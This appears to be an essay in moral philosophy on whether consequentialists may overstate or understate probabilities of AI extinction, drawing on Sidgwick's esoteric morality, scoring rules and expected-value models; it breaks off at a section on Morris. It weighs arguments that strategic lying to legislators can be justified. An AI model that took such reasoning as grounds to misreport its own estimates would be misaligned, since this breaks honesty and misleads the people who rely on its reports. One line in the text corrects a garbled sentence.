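# Consequentialist arguments for misreporting catastrophe probabilities, and the rule-based replies

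## What it means to misreport the probability of a catastrophe

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories in which the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. Useful lies have always been an awkward case for it, and misreported probabilities are a modern example. People who warn of a possible catastrophe usually have to say how likely they think it is. Their listeners can rarely check the figure, and one that is too high or too low may lead to better policy than the honest one. Whether a consequentialist should then give the false figure is a question for moral philosophy, but the answer depends a good deal on how communication works.

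Suppose an advocate works for a group that wants stricter rules on artificial intelligence. After studying the evidence and listening to people who disagree with her, she thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years. A legislator who must soon vote on a safety bill asks for her estimate. She expects him to dismiss the risk if she says 5% and to vote for the bill if she says 20%. A different legislator might dismiss her as a fanatic if she said 5% but listen if she said 1%.

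Legislators have begun to ask about the risk of an AI catastrophe. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the sudden spread of such figures from specialists to "lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people", and reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was convening colleagues for a briefing. The advocate's 5% is ordinary among such estimates. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was also 5% and the mean was 14.4%, although the question covered a hundred years and counted permanent disempowerment along with extinction.

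### Credence, stated number and misreporting

A person's *credence* in an event is the probability she assigns to it. Her *stated number* is the probability she tells others. She *misreports* when she states a number she does not believe, intending listeners to take it for her credence. She *overstates* if the number is above her credence and *understates* if it is below. The advocate overstates if she tells the legislator 20% and understates if she tells him 1%.

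A speaker can honestly report a probability that has little evidence behind it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has attacked the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton for putting the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Hinton himself calls his figure of 10–20% more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. Huang is objecting to the evidence for the number, but whether a speaker misreports depends on whether the number matches what they believe, even if that belief is a gut feeling. If the advocate says 20% while believing 5%, she misreports even if better evidence later persuades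 everyone that 20% was the sensible figure.

A motive to misreport a probability doesn't establish that someone has misreported it. Huang has put the chance that AI destroys the world by 2030 at zero. According to NDTV Profit, Hinton answers that people who say such things have a large financial interest in AI not slowing down. He may be right, but people often come to believe what suits them, and someone who gives a probability they sincerely believe is not misreporting it.

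Whether a speaker misreports also depends on what listeners take the number to mean. A debater assigned the pessimistic side of a motion can say 20% without misreporting, and so can an engineer who says "let's plan as if it were 20%", because the audience knows that neither is stating their own credence.

### Nearby things that are not misreporting

The advocate could decline to give a number. Her silence might mislead the legislator, especially if he assumes that only people with embarrassing numbers keep quiet, but she would not have stated anything he could mistake for her credence.

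A speaker whose credence is 5.3%, or a vague range between 4% and 7%, can fairly round it to "about one in twenty". Rounding stops being innocent when she picks the direction for its effect and the listener would have acted differently on the unrounded figure. Few listeners would call it rounding to report a credence of 5% as "one in ten", since that doubles the number.

A harder case arises when speaker and audience understand an honest number differently. Axios observed that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave a one-in-ten chance of a crash. Hinton encourages something like the outsiders' interpretation. In an interview with The Guardian, quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, he compared the risk to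 a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board, and said, "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk." He can say this honestly if he also believes the number, but it shows where the temptation to misreport comes from. If a number is meant to convey seriousness, a larger one may convey it better, and a speaker can move from the number she believes to a more effective one without noticing.

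The advocate can also choose which true facts to stress. She might tell the legislator Hubinger's and Hinton's figures and leave out the fact that her own is lower. Each sentence would be true, but he would probably conclude that she more or less agreed with them. A consequentialist can't excuse this merely because the sentences were true, since the legislator may end up believing much the same thing as if she had said "20%". Still, she has not presented a figure as her own. If he asks what she thinks, she must answer, and the question of misreporting comes up only then.

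Campaigning for a second-best policy is also different from misreporting a probability. Suppose someone thinks a moratorium on the largest AI systems would be best, but argues for licensing because she judges that no parliament will pass a moratorium. She has stated no probability, and politicians often support their second choice. People disagree about whether she is lying if she hides her first choice, and that dispute belongs with the case for stating a lower probability.

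### Hinton's two numbers

A useful comparison with misreporting is the practice of reporting a view adjusted for other people's opinions. Hinton did this openly in June 2024, in a question-and-answer session with METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. He said that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but did not say so because other people thought it was lower. He gave about 10 to 20% as a plausible figure after allowing for the opinions of everybody he knew.

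Forecasters have names for the two figures. The first is an *independent impression*, the probability a person would reach from her own reading of the evidence alone. The second is an *all-things-considered view*, the probability she holds once she has also treated the disagreement of other informed people as evidence. The gap between them can be large without any dishonesty. Suppose someone's own reading points to 50%, her colleagues average 5%, and she gives her own reading a quarter of the weight. Her adjusted figure is then 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 16%. (Hinton offered no formula; the weights here only show how a figure in his range could arise.)

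If Hinton really lowers his estimate because other people disagree, then 10–20% is his credence and he reports it correctly. His wording leaves some room for another reading, in which he still believed the higher figure after hearing everyone out and gave the lower one because it was easier to defend in company. In that case, giving the lower figure without explanation would understate his credence. The first reading seems likelier, because he cited disagreement, which is evidence about the risk, and said nothing about how an audience would react.

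*Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled: "The first reading is the likelier, because the reason he gave was the existence of disagreement, which is evidence about the risk, and he said nothing about how an audience would react."*

Hinton's later remarks fit the adjusted figure. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate", that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, and that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. These remarks don't show whether his independent impression is still above 50%. A speaker can remove that doubt by giving both numbers and saying which is which, as Hinton did in 2024.

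The advocate's 5% is her all-things-considered view. It already takes into account the views of Hinton, Huang and everyone else, so she can't defend reporting 20% as a concession to people who worry more than she does.

### Why no score can discipline a forecast of extinction

Weather forecasters also state probabilities that nobody can check on the day, and statisticians keep them honest with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which a forecaster expects the best score by stating her real credence. The best known is the Brier score. Write $p$ for the stated number and $o$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is $(p-o)^2$, and lower is better. A forecaster whose credence is $q$ expects a score of

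$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

She has no control over the second term on the right. The first is zero only when $p=q$, so any departure from her credence makes her expected score worse. For the advocate, with a credence of 5%, the figures are these:

| Stated number | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Score she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0500 |
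| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0491 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| 20% | 0.6400 | 0.0400 | 0.0700 |

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. But if the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to record the scores if it happens. Forecasters can only receive a score if it doesn't happen, and then the best score goes to whoever said 0%. The rule is then no longer proper, since someone who cared only about the score she might live to see would report the lowest probability she could.

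The legislator also learns very little from survival about which number was right. Suppose he starts out thinking 5% and 20% equally plausible as the true risk, and ten years pass without extinction. That result had a probability of 0.95 under the first hypothesis and 0.80 under the second, so his confidence in 5% should rise from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. To reach odds of twenty to one in favor of 5%, he would need eighteen such decades in a row, each with the same independent risk, whereas a daily weather forecaster gets eighteen trials in under three weeks.

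A bet can get round part of the difficulty if the sceptic pays first. He gives the advocate 100 pounds today, and she repays a larger sum in ten years if anyone is alive to collect it. Ignoring ordinary interest, someone with a credence of 5% breaks even at a repayment of about 105 pounds, and someone with a credence of 20% at 125. An advocate who says 20% but refuses to repay 115 therefore looks suspicious. However, she might just dislike debt, and over ten years the two break-even points differ by less than two percentage points of interest a year. Legislators also don't make witnesses bet. The remaining possibility is *exposure*, in which listeners discover that a stated number was not the speaker's credence. That discovery would have to come from something like a leaked message rather than from the event itself.

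### Three ways of judging by consequences

According to *act consequentialism*, an act is right if no available alternative has better expected consequences. A person deciding whether to lie therefore compares the probable consequences of lying with those of the other options.

According to *rule consequentialism*, an act is right if it is allowed by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best expected consequences. Rule consequentialists compare whole codes of conduct, so an act can be wrong even if it would have done more good than the alternatives.

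*Two-level consequentialism* is the view that consequences are the final standard, but that people usually do best by following firm rules rather than calculating case by case. Its defenders reserve calculation for choosing the rules and for unusual situations in which the rules conflict or give no guidance.

Suppose a friend is about to go on stage and asks whether her song is any good. It is mediocre, but "it's wonderful" would steady her nerves. An act consequentialist judges this particular lie by its effects, so he should tell it if it would help her sing and do no harm later. A rule consequentialist asks what would happen if people generally accepted a rule of praising every nervous performer. Performers would learn to discount the praise and it would steady nobody, so he may well conclude that the lie is wrong even though this one would have worked. A two-level consequentialist agrees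 that the lie might have the best result, but he finds something true and kind to say instead. He thinks that friends are poor judges of when to lie, because they notice the performer's relief and miss the later harm, and that someone with a settled habit of tactful honesty will do more good over a lifetime.

Many people would object that all three omit the main point, that lying is wrong in itself. Immanuel Kant held that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Milder versions of the view allow a lie when enough is at stake, but still count it as a wrong that the stakes must outweigh, apart from any harm it does. On Kant's view the advocate must not say 20%, whatever it would achieve, and on the milder views she needs a very strong excuse. The dispute that concerns us here is among people who judge her answer by its consequences. They count the number's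 falsity against it only because of its effects on the legislator's vote and everything that follows.

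## The case for stating a higher number than one believes

The advocate who believes 5% and is thinking of saying 20% could defend the higher number like this:

1. The legislator will under-react to 5% and make a worse choice than he should.
2. A higher number will move him towards the better choice.
3. The expected gain from moving him is greater than all the expected costs of misreporting, including the loss of whatever she could have achieved honestly.
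4. Nothing except expected consequences bears on what she ought to say.

If all four premises are true, she ought to overstate the probability. Act consequentialism would require this rather than merely permit it, so saying 5% would be wrong.

Anyone who thinks lying is wrong in itself will reject premise 4. People who accept premise 4 still have to ask whether the other three premises are ever true together, and whether an act can be right if it would stop being right as soon as people heard about it.

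### Why the listener must be making a mistake

The case for overstating the probability of extinction needs premise 1, because the stakes alone are not enough. However terrible extinction would be, getting people to take it more seriously is not necessarily an improvement if they share the advocate's values and reason well.

Suppose a bill would remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction, however large that risk is. If the risk is 5%, the bill cuts it to 4.95%. With 8 billion people alive, a cut of 0.05 percentage points saves 4 million expected lives. If the risk is 20%, the bill cuts it to 19.8% and saves 16 million. The bill would also cause some deaths, perhaps by delaying new medicines, and a legislator will vote for it only if it saves more expected lives than it takes.

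Whether he hears 5% or 20%, he votes for the bill if it would result in 1 million deaths and against it if it would result in 30 million. The false number changes his vote only when the bill would result in between 4 million and 16 million deaths, and by the advocate's own estimate every bill in that range does more harm than good. If the bill would result in 10 million deaths, her lie would get him to vote for an expected net loss of 6 million lives. More generally, someone who already picks the best option given a probability can't do better, judged by that probability, by acting on a different one.

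So the advocate needs to say what the legislator is getting wrong. He might treat any probability below 10% as zero. He might accept the figure and still not feel moved by it. Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, describe the same thing in people who believe their own carbon emissions do some harm but go on emitting, and call it a *motivational gap*. Or he might care only about his constituents and ignore everyone else who would die. In that case his reasoning may be fine and she objects to his values, so overstating the probability gets him to act on her values without persuading him of them. An act consequentialist has no special objection to that, but the advocate then has to be right about the values as well as the risk.

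She also has to know how large the legislator's mistake is. If he reacts to every probability as a sensible person would react to a quarter of it, then stating 20% produces the right response. But a colleague who reacts sensibly to probabilities will respond four times too strongly to the same number, and a number given at a public hearing reaches both of them. The colleague may also reuse it on a later bill whose costs do fall between 4 million and 16 million lives.

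### Weighing the gain against exposure

Suppose that the legislator does under-react, and that the bill's own costs are small enough to ignore. One witness rarely decides a vote, so let the effect of the lie be modest: if nobody detects it, saying 20% raises the bill's chance of passing by $g$ = 5 percentage points compared with saying 5%. Exposure before the vote lowers the bill's chance by $L$ = 20 points, because its opponents can then present the whole campaign as dishonest. Let $q$ be the probability of exposure. The net value of the lie, in expected lives, is

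$$4{,}000{,}000 \times [(1-q)g - qL].$$

| Probability of exposure, $q$ | Expected gain, $(1-q)g$ | Expected loss, $qL$ | Net expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 points | 2 points | +100,000 |
| 20% | 4 points | 4 points | 0 |
| 30% | 3.5 points | 6 points | −100,000 |

The lie breaks even when $q = g/(g+L)$, which here is 5/25, or 20%. These values of $g$ and $L$ are illustrative, and how listeners treat an exposed speaker is an empirical question. If the advocate has to repeat her number at ten hearings before the vote, and each carries an independent 5% chance of exposure, she has about a 40% chance of being exposed at least once. To stay below 20% overall, she would need to keep the chance at each hearing to about 2%.

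The size of the catastrophe doesn't appear inside the brackets, so it scales the figures in the last column without changing their signs. If ten times as many people would die, every figure grows tenfold. The same is true if the advocate counts all the future generations who would never be born. Exposure damages the bill that the lie was supposed to help, so higher stakes increase the harm from failure and the value of success by the same factor. At a 30% chance of exposure, the more is at stake, the more she should expect to lose by lying, so high stakes are a reason to keep her scruples rather than set them aside.

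Whether the lie is worthwhile can depend on the stakes if exposure also does harm elsewhere. For example, the advocate's institute might also give advice on vaccines, which a scandal would lead people to ignore. If that harm amounts to $C$ lives, the net value of the lie falls by $qC$. With a 10% chance of exposure, the lie is worth 100,000 expected lives before subtracting this harm, so it is still worthwhile if $C$ is under 1 million. If the catastrophe would kill 8 million people instead of 8 billion, the same lie would be worth only 100 expected lives, and any $C$ above 1,000 would rule it out.

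The stakes also matter if she gives up premise 4 and holds that a lie is a wrong which only a large enough benefit can outweigh. She might then refuse to lie to save a hundred lives but be willing to lie to save a hundred thousand. In both cases, though, the stakes can favour lying only if the lie helps the cause it is meant to serve.

### Sidgwick and acts that are right only in secret

The advocate can't announce her policy, because overstating can be right only while her listeners don't know she is doing it. If she told the committee that advocates should overstate whenever it helps, the members would discount her 20%, and premise 2 would fail.

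The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw that a consequentialist has to accept acts like this. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reprints his passage from *The Methods of Ethics* on exceptions to ordinary moral rules. Sidgwick argued that a community of enlightened utilitarians might recognise such exceptions safely, but that a utilitarian who teaches them in the community he actually lives in may do more harm by weakening people's existing morality than good by refining it. Before making or recommending an exception, a utilitarian should therefore ask who will hear about it. Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do in comparative secrecy what would be "wrong to do in the face of the world". By the same reasoning, he held that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

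Philosophers call this doctrine *esoteric morality*. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended it in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), with an example for each part of Sidgwick's claim. In one, soldiers bring a deserter before their general. The penalty is life imprisonment, but the man has two small children, and only one or two trustworthy people know what he did. The general gives him duties behind the lines, orders everyone to keep quiet and has the records destroyed. It would be wrong to do this publicly, because the army would fight much less well if it learned that fathers of small children could desert without punishment, but doing it secretly helps a family and harms nobody.

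De Lazari-Radek and Singer also discuss a well-known objection to consequentialism, in which a surgeon could let a patient die on the operating table and use his organs to save four others without anyone ever suspecting. They agree that a consequentialist must call the killing right if the secrecy is perfect and the surgeon will never be tempted to repeat it under riskier conditions, but they deny that this discredits the theory. Real surgeons never have such guarantees, and the more often they did this, the more likely patients would be to find out and avoid hospitals. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore say we should tell doctors, even in private, never to consider it.

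Overstating a probability is more like the general's act than the surgeon's, since it breaks a rule that most people think has some exceptions. But unlike the general, who can destroy the records, the advocate may be unable to hide what she did, because she may have told friends and colleagues her real number or posted it on a forecasting site years ago.

The advocate also has to accept the same conduct from other people. De Lazari-Radek and Singer hold that anyone who practises esoteric morality should ask whether she would agree to someone else doing the same, including keeping it secret, in relevantly similar circumstances. A lobbyist for an AI company might sincerely think that delay will cause millions of deaths by holding back new medicines. If he believes the probability of catastrophe is 5% and tells the legislator it is 0.1%, the advocate can say that he is mistaken about the consequences,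 but she can't complain that he lied.

### Whether morality has to be public

Many philosophers reject any moral theory that depends on secrecy. Kurt Baier called esoteric morality a contradiction in terms, and Bernard Gert defined morality as a public system that everyone under it understands. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that a definition can't settle what someone should do. The general still has to decide what to do with the deserter, and he can sensibly ask whether the best reasons favour quietly letting the deserter go, even if that doesn't count as a "moral" question.

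John Rawls, the most influential defender of publicity, treated it as a reasonable requirement rather than a matter of definition. It requires that people could all accept a set of moral principles and openly acknowledge them to one another. *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (Eggleston 2013) distinguishes this requirement from two weaker ones. One rules out any theory that implies that, in some circumstances, nobody ought to believe it. The other rules out any theory that implies that some people ought not to believe it. The advocate's policy certainly fails Rawls's test, because she can't acknowledge it to the legislator. It is less clear whether it fails the weaker ones, because the legislator could be an act consequentialist himself and still believe her, provided it didn't occur to him that she was one too.

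Eggleston rejects all three. He argues that they beg the question against consequentialism, which holds that we should judge acts by their consequences, including the acts of teaching or concealing a moral theory. He also argues that almost every moral theory fails even the weakest test. If a theory includes a duty to prevent disasters, and the only way to prevent one would cause everybody to stop believing the theory, its followers would still have a duty to prevent the disaster. Eggleston admits that such situations are unlikely, and his argument only requires that they be possible. The advocate, however, would need secrecy every time she testified.

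Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, replies that people who all accept a theory could agree in public to set it aside in an emergency, much as a constitution can allow a president to suspend some of its provisions. A theory used this way would not be esoteric. This may justify emergency powers, which work when everyone knows about them. It won't help the advocate, because legislators who had agreed in advance that witnesses might overstate in an emergency would then discount their testimony.

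### Government House

Bernard Williams's objection was more political. He called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a colonial governor, because it suits an elite that manages other people through beliefs the elite doesn't share. De Lazari-Radek and Singer imagine white administrators debating how best to rule the natives. They think the objection is mainly that the administrators can discuss their plans with each other and with the imperial government, but not with the people affected, so they will tend to persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone.

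The advocate has no power over the legislator, and it would be odd to call her a colonial governor. She does share the governor's difficulty in getting criticism. Suppose she has underestimated how much the bill would delay new medicines. The legislator might know better, but he can't tell her that the delay outweighs a cut from 5% to 4.95% if he thinks the cut is from 20% to 19.8%. She can test her real reasoning only on people who already know her real number, and most of them are probably on her side. (Whether she should trust her own estimate in these conditions is a question for two-level consequentialism.)

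De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that this danger is real and count it among five consequentialist reasons for openness. Societies do better with a shared moral code that people trust, and open discussion exposes mistakes. Elites reliably find justifications for their own privileges. Parents and teachers can't pass on a secret morality to children without training a secret class of them. The fifth reason is that most people prefer not to be deceived, and on some versions of utilitarianism an unmet preference is bad for a person even if he never finds out.

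That last cost arises even when nobody discovers the exaggeration, so it doesn't shrink as $q$ does. But it is hard to believe that a committee's frustrated preferences could outweigh 100,000 lives. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that consequentialists should usually avoid esoteric morality, particularly when it promises only modest gains, but can't rule it out. So for the advocate, the Government House objection adds to the costs in premise 3 but doesn't affect premise 4.

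People who defend the doctrine in print may also lose credibility. Singer first argued that well-off people should give away nearly everything they can spare, and later promoted a target of around 10% of income. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan suspects that the lower target is tactical, since "a true utilitarian is morally obliged to conceal what true utilitarianism requires". Singer had said openly in 2002 that if a demanding standard does less good than a modest one, we ought to advocate the modest one. But Caplan's suspicion is reasonable about anyone who holds this view. A legislator who knew that the advocate held it would have reason to doubt her even when she sincerely said 5%.

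### Hooker on right acts that deserve blame

Brad Hooker, a rule consequentialist, rejected Sidgwick's kind of duplicity even when it would do the most good. He imagined a world with one genius and a million people who can understand only very simple rules. The genius could do more good by following subtler rules, but Hooker thought he should follow the same simple rules as everyone else, except to avert a disaster. De Lazari-Radek and Singer object that only a non-consequentialist attachment to a shared code could justify this. They add that the exception for disasters would still permit secrecy. This matters a great deal to rule consequentialism when the disaster is human extinction.

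In *Publicity in morality* (2010), Hooker replied that moral rules must be suitable for people to know, teach and use to justify themselves to others. He also pointed out that act consequentialists judge everything by its consequences, including blame, punishment and even feelings of guilt. So an act might be right because it produces the most good, and other people might be right to punish it for the same reason.

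Suppose it really was best for the advocate to say 20%, and a journalist then discovers that she believed 5%. It might now be best for everyone to condemn her, so that other witnesses don't try the same thing, and for her institute to dismiss her. Perhaps she ought to feel ashamed, if shame would make her more careful next time. The act consequentialist still says that she did the right thing. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer already concede that people should generally make decisions by rules and that public morality should consist of rules. He argues that if nobody should be blamed for following the best rules, we have strong reason to think that those same rules determine what is right and wrong.

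A defender can answer that Hooker conflates the question of what an advocate should say to the legislator with the question of how a journalist should treat an advocate who lied. The two acts have different consequences, so the answers may differ. De Lazari-Radek and Singer even think it is good that readers resist their conclusion, because a public that disapproves of secret exceptions will make fewer bad ones.

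This answer is consistent, but it leaves the word "right" with very little public use, because nobody could safely praise the advocate, advise her to overstate the probability or teach her example to others. Those who think that calling an act wrong just means that people should blame whoever does it will side with Hooker, while those who think that moral theory has to tell a person what to do, even when nobody else will ever hear of it, will side with Sidgwick.

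### Cholbi on knowing what a burden is like

Cholbi thinks that most of the usual objections to esoteric morality fail. Consequentialists already think that deception is sometimes right, so calling esoteric morality deceptive or elitist won't persuade them. If it is called unfair to the people it is hidden from, they can decline to blame those people for breaking a standard that nobody showed them. The duty to follow evidence may also give way to a moral duty when the two conflict, so it doesn't help to cite the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford's view that we must never suppress evidence.

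Cholbi's own objection is about knowledge. Any moral theory will burden some people and benefit others, and the people who bear the burdens are usually the best judges of how heavy they are. An outsider can't fully learn from testimony what it is like to lose a home or raise a child. So a theorist who wants to know whether a distribution of burdens is justified must ask the people affected whether they can accept it. Their answers are evidence, which even a consequentialist needs, though they can be wrong. Cholbi's example is Ebenezer Scrooge, who finds ordinary moral demands excessive and doesn't notice the demands he makes on his clerk. Cholbi then argues that the parts of a moral theory stand or fall together. If people reject their burdens, any part of the theory might be to blame, so they should get to examine all of it.

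Defenders of esoteric morality could ask people how heavy their burdens are and still keep the theory to themselves. Cholbi anticipates this and argues that theorists who listened to people about their burdens would have little excuse for ignoring their views on everything else. That doesn't seem to follow, since a doctor should believe her patient about how much his knee hurts but needn't consult him about anatomy.

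Cholbi's point is a stronger objection to overstating the number than to esoteric theories in general. The advocate can ask patients how much they would suffer if new medicines arrived late. For premise 3, however, she needs to know whether a slightly smaller chance of extinction is worth that suffering. She can't get their considered answer without telling them how much smaller, which means revealing the number she is hiding. She could guess what they would say, but the more the bill would burden people, the more she would want to ask them, and a false number makes their answers useless to her.

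### A secret morality for the climate

The closest parallel to the advocate's argument in another field is a proposal about climate change. One person's emissions seem to make no difference to the harm from climate change, so an act consequentialist apparently has no reason to cut his own. If everyone reasons this way, the result is very bad. Voiron and Puumala ask whether act consequentialists could avoid this result by misleading people about morality. They suggest three methods. A consequentialist could promote principles he doesn't believe, such as a duty of personal integrity that forbids waste whatever its effects. He could exaggerate principles he does believe, so that people think they owe more than they do. Or he could keep quiet when others defend useful principles he thinks are mistaken.

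They note that this reverses the usual direction of esoteric morality. Singer asks for 10%, which is less than he thinks people owe, whereas a climate consequentialist would ask for more. They consider whether this would be too demanding, and answer that the consequentialist should press only for cuts in luxuries such as long-distance holidays, and that the danger of runaway warming justifies some excess. The advocate faces a similar problem, because if she overstates the probability and the legislator over-reacts, patients and workers who never heard her testify may be harmed.

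Voiron and Puumala conclude that the strategy is consistent with act consequentialism and that a consequentialist may use it when it would work. But they argue that a climate consequentialist may exaggerate only what people owe, never what the climate is doing, because public trust in science is already low in some groups and he should never risk damaging it further. The advocate's 20% would break this rule, since she would be misleading people about how likely something is. Voiron and Puumala also doubt that researchers should use the strategy at all in their own work, and this doubt is relevant here because many of the people whose numbers have become famous, including Hinton, are scientists.

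It isn't obvious that the distinction between exaggerating principles and misstating facts is clear enough to support this argument. One of Voiron and Puumala's own examples of an exaggerated principle is telling people about the average harm that one person's emissions can be expected to do. By one estimate, the average American's emissions cause serious suffering or death to two future people. Voiron and Puumala propose presenting the link between individual and harm in a simplified and emotive form, although they find the more complicated account persuasive. A listener could easily come away with a false factual belief about cause and effect.

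Voiron and Puumala's ban is also stricter than act consequentialism allows. They give a good consequentialist reason not to lie about facts, but the harm they describe has to be weighed against the benefit of lying, like $C$ above. It can justify "never" only if it always outweighs that benefit. They point out that nobody can tell a principle someone secretly rejects from one he sincerely holds, because the words are the same. The same is true of an insincere 20%. Instruments can catch someone who lies about the temperature of the oceans, but no measurement would reveal that the advocate really believed 5%. If she is careful, the risk to science from her single lie could be quite small. The ban makes much more sense as a rule for everyone who speaks about catastrophes than as a verdict on one well-hidden lie.

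### Whether the true number is enough

A simpler reply to the whole argument is that 5% is already alarming. If a 5% risk justifies the bill, the advocate can say so without giving a false number.

A government can justify spending heavily on a small cut in extinction risk even if it gives no weight to foreigners or future generations. Suppose a country has 100 million people, and its government will spend up to 5 million dollars to prevent one expected death among them. Cutting the risk from 5% to 4.95% would prevent 50,000 expected deaths in that country, so by its own standard the government should be willing to pay 250 billion dollars. If the risk were only 1% and a policy again removed a hundredth of it, the government should still be willing to pay 50 billion.

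This changes what the advocate should compare her lie with. So far $g$ has measured the lie against a bare statement of "5%", but premise 3 requires her to compare it with the best honest testimony she could give. She could take the legislator through the calculation, or compare the risk to boarding a plane with a one-in-twenty chance of crashing. Suppose that this raises the bill's chance of passing by 3 points and carries no risk of exposure. Lying is then better only if

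$$(1-q)g - qL > 0.03.$$

With $g$ and $L$ as before, the lie now breaks even at an 8% chance of exposure, down from 20%. At a 10% chance, lying is expected to save 20,000 fewer lives than honesty, rather than 100,000 more as it first appeared.

She might both overstate the risk and explain carefully why a 20% risk is serious. But to the extent that the explanation works, the legislator stops under-reacting, and a false number can then only leave his choice unchanged or make it worse. The overstatement is useful only for correcting whatever under-reaction remains after the best honest explanation.

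Some mistake may well remain. Voiron and Puumala consider a similar reply to their own proposal, which is that people have plenty of honest reasons to cut emissions, such as cleaner air and the welfare of farm animals, so perhaps nobody needs to mislead them. They answer that these reasons would disappear if the side benefits did, and that people often fail to act on them anyway. The first answer doesn't apply to the advocate, because her honest reason is the very risk she wants to reduce, but the second does. Showing that 5% justifies the bill shows how the legislator ought to vote, while premise 1 is about how he will vote. He might follow every step of the calculation, agree that his government should pay 250 billion dollars, and still vote against the bill because 5% sounds to him like something that won't happen.

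## The case for stating a lower number than one believes

The advocate's other legislator would dismiss her as a fanatic if she said 5%, but he might listen if she said 1%. Her argument for lying to him has the same four premises as before, except that the number she gives is lower than the one she believes, rather than higher. She thinks a legislator who shrugs at 5% believes her but reacts too weakly, whereas this one wouldn't believe her because he would treat the number as evidence about what kind of person she is.

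### When a smaller number persuades more

Suppose he starts out thinking that the risk is practically zero, and moves some fraction $t$ of the way towards whatever number she states. On hearing 1% he moves 80% of the way and ends up at 0.8%. On hearing 5% he decides that she is a crank, moves 10% of the way and ends up at 0.5%. The false number has then left him closer to her real credence than the true one would. In general, 1% works better than 5% only if

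$$t(1\%) \times 1\% > t(5\%) \times 5\%,$$

so his trust has to fall by more than a factor of five when she gives the honest figure. That is a steep fall. If he moved even 20% of the way on hearing 5%, he would end up at 1%, which is as far as the lower number could ever take him.

She may care less about his final probability than about whether he listens to the rest of her testimony. Suppose she wants companies to report dangerous incidents to a regulator, a cheap measure that makes almost as much sense if the probability of catastrophe is 1% as if it is 5%. If he ends the meeting when she says "5%", he never hears the proposal. People who hold back their views on AI usually give a reason like this. They talk of the *Overton window*, the range of positions that politicians can take seriously at a given time, and expect that politicians will stop listening to anyone who steps outside it,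 even on measures that could pass.

But the lower number also limits what she can ask for. The bill that would remove one hundredth of the risk saves 4 million expected lives at the 5% she believes, but only 800,000 at the 1% she states. If the bill would cause 2 million deaths by delaying new medicines, she thinks he should vote for it, but her testimony gives him good reason to vote against it. Understating therefore suits an advocate with modest demands, but may weaken the case for a larger one, such as a moratorium.

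### Quiet influence, panic and the race

Influence inside a company or a ministry often depends on seeming moderate. Luke Muehlhauser, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that dozens of people working for years, largely out of public view, produced most of the concrete progress on the worst AI risks. His examples include the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, and export controls on advanced chips. He thinks public argument can have only limited effect while the evidence is this unclear and AI has killed so few people.

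This argument for quiet work doesn't require anyone to give a false number. Muehlhauser also wants people with the starkest views to argue for them loudly and repeatedly, because he considers the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He has published his own independent impression, held since 2010, that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, everyone will probably die or be severely disempowered, though his all-things-considered view is more agnostic. An official could follow his example by not volunteering her number but giving the real one if asked.

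One critic of Muehlhauser's position guessed, without much confidence, that the quiet efforts had done more harm than good. In the critic's view, the export controls contributed to a race between the United States and China, the companies' voluntary policies delayed regulation, and people who couldn't discuss their real motives made worse decisions. Neither side can show what would have happened if the same people had spoken more openly.

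Some people would understate the risk to avoid panic. A listener who believes that he and his children may well die soon could despair, or support something reckless. However, by September 2026 millions of people were already hearing figures of 10% or more, and one more witness saying 5% would hardly frighten them.

Others worry that warnings about AI advertise the technology. Saying that AI might kill everyone implies that somebody may soon build a machine powerful enough to do it, and a general who hears this may want his country to build it first. He may judge the risk correctly and still care more about a rival getting there. But he would learn nearly as much about the machine's power from "1%" as from "5%", so this worry favours saying nothing over giving a lower number.

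### Morris on the adviser who fears looking biased

The economist Stephen Morris showed in *Political Correctness* (2001) that an adviser who shares her listener's goals exactly can still have a reason to lie to him. His model explains how a conscientious person comes to understate a risk and why doing so may not help her.

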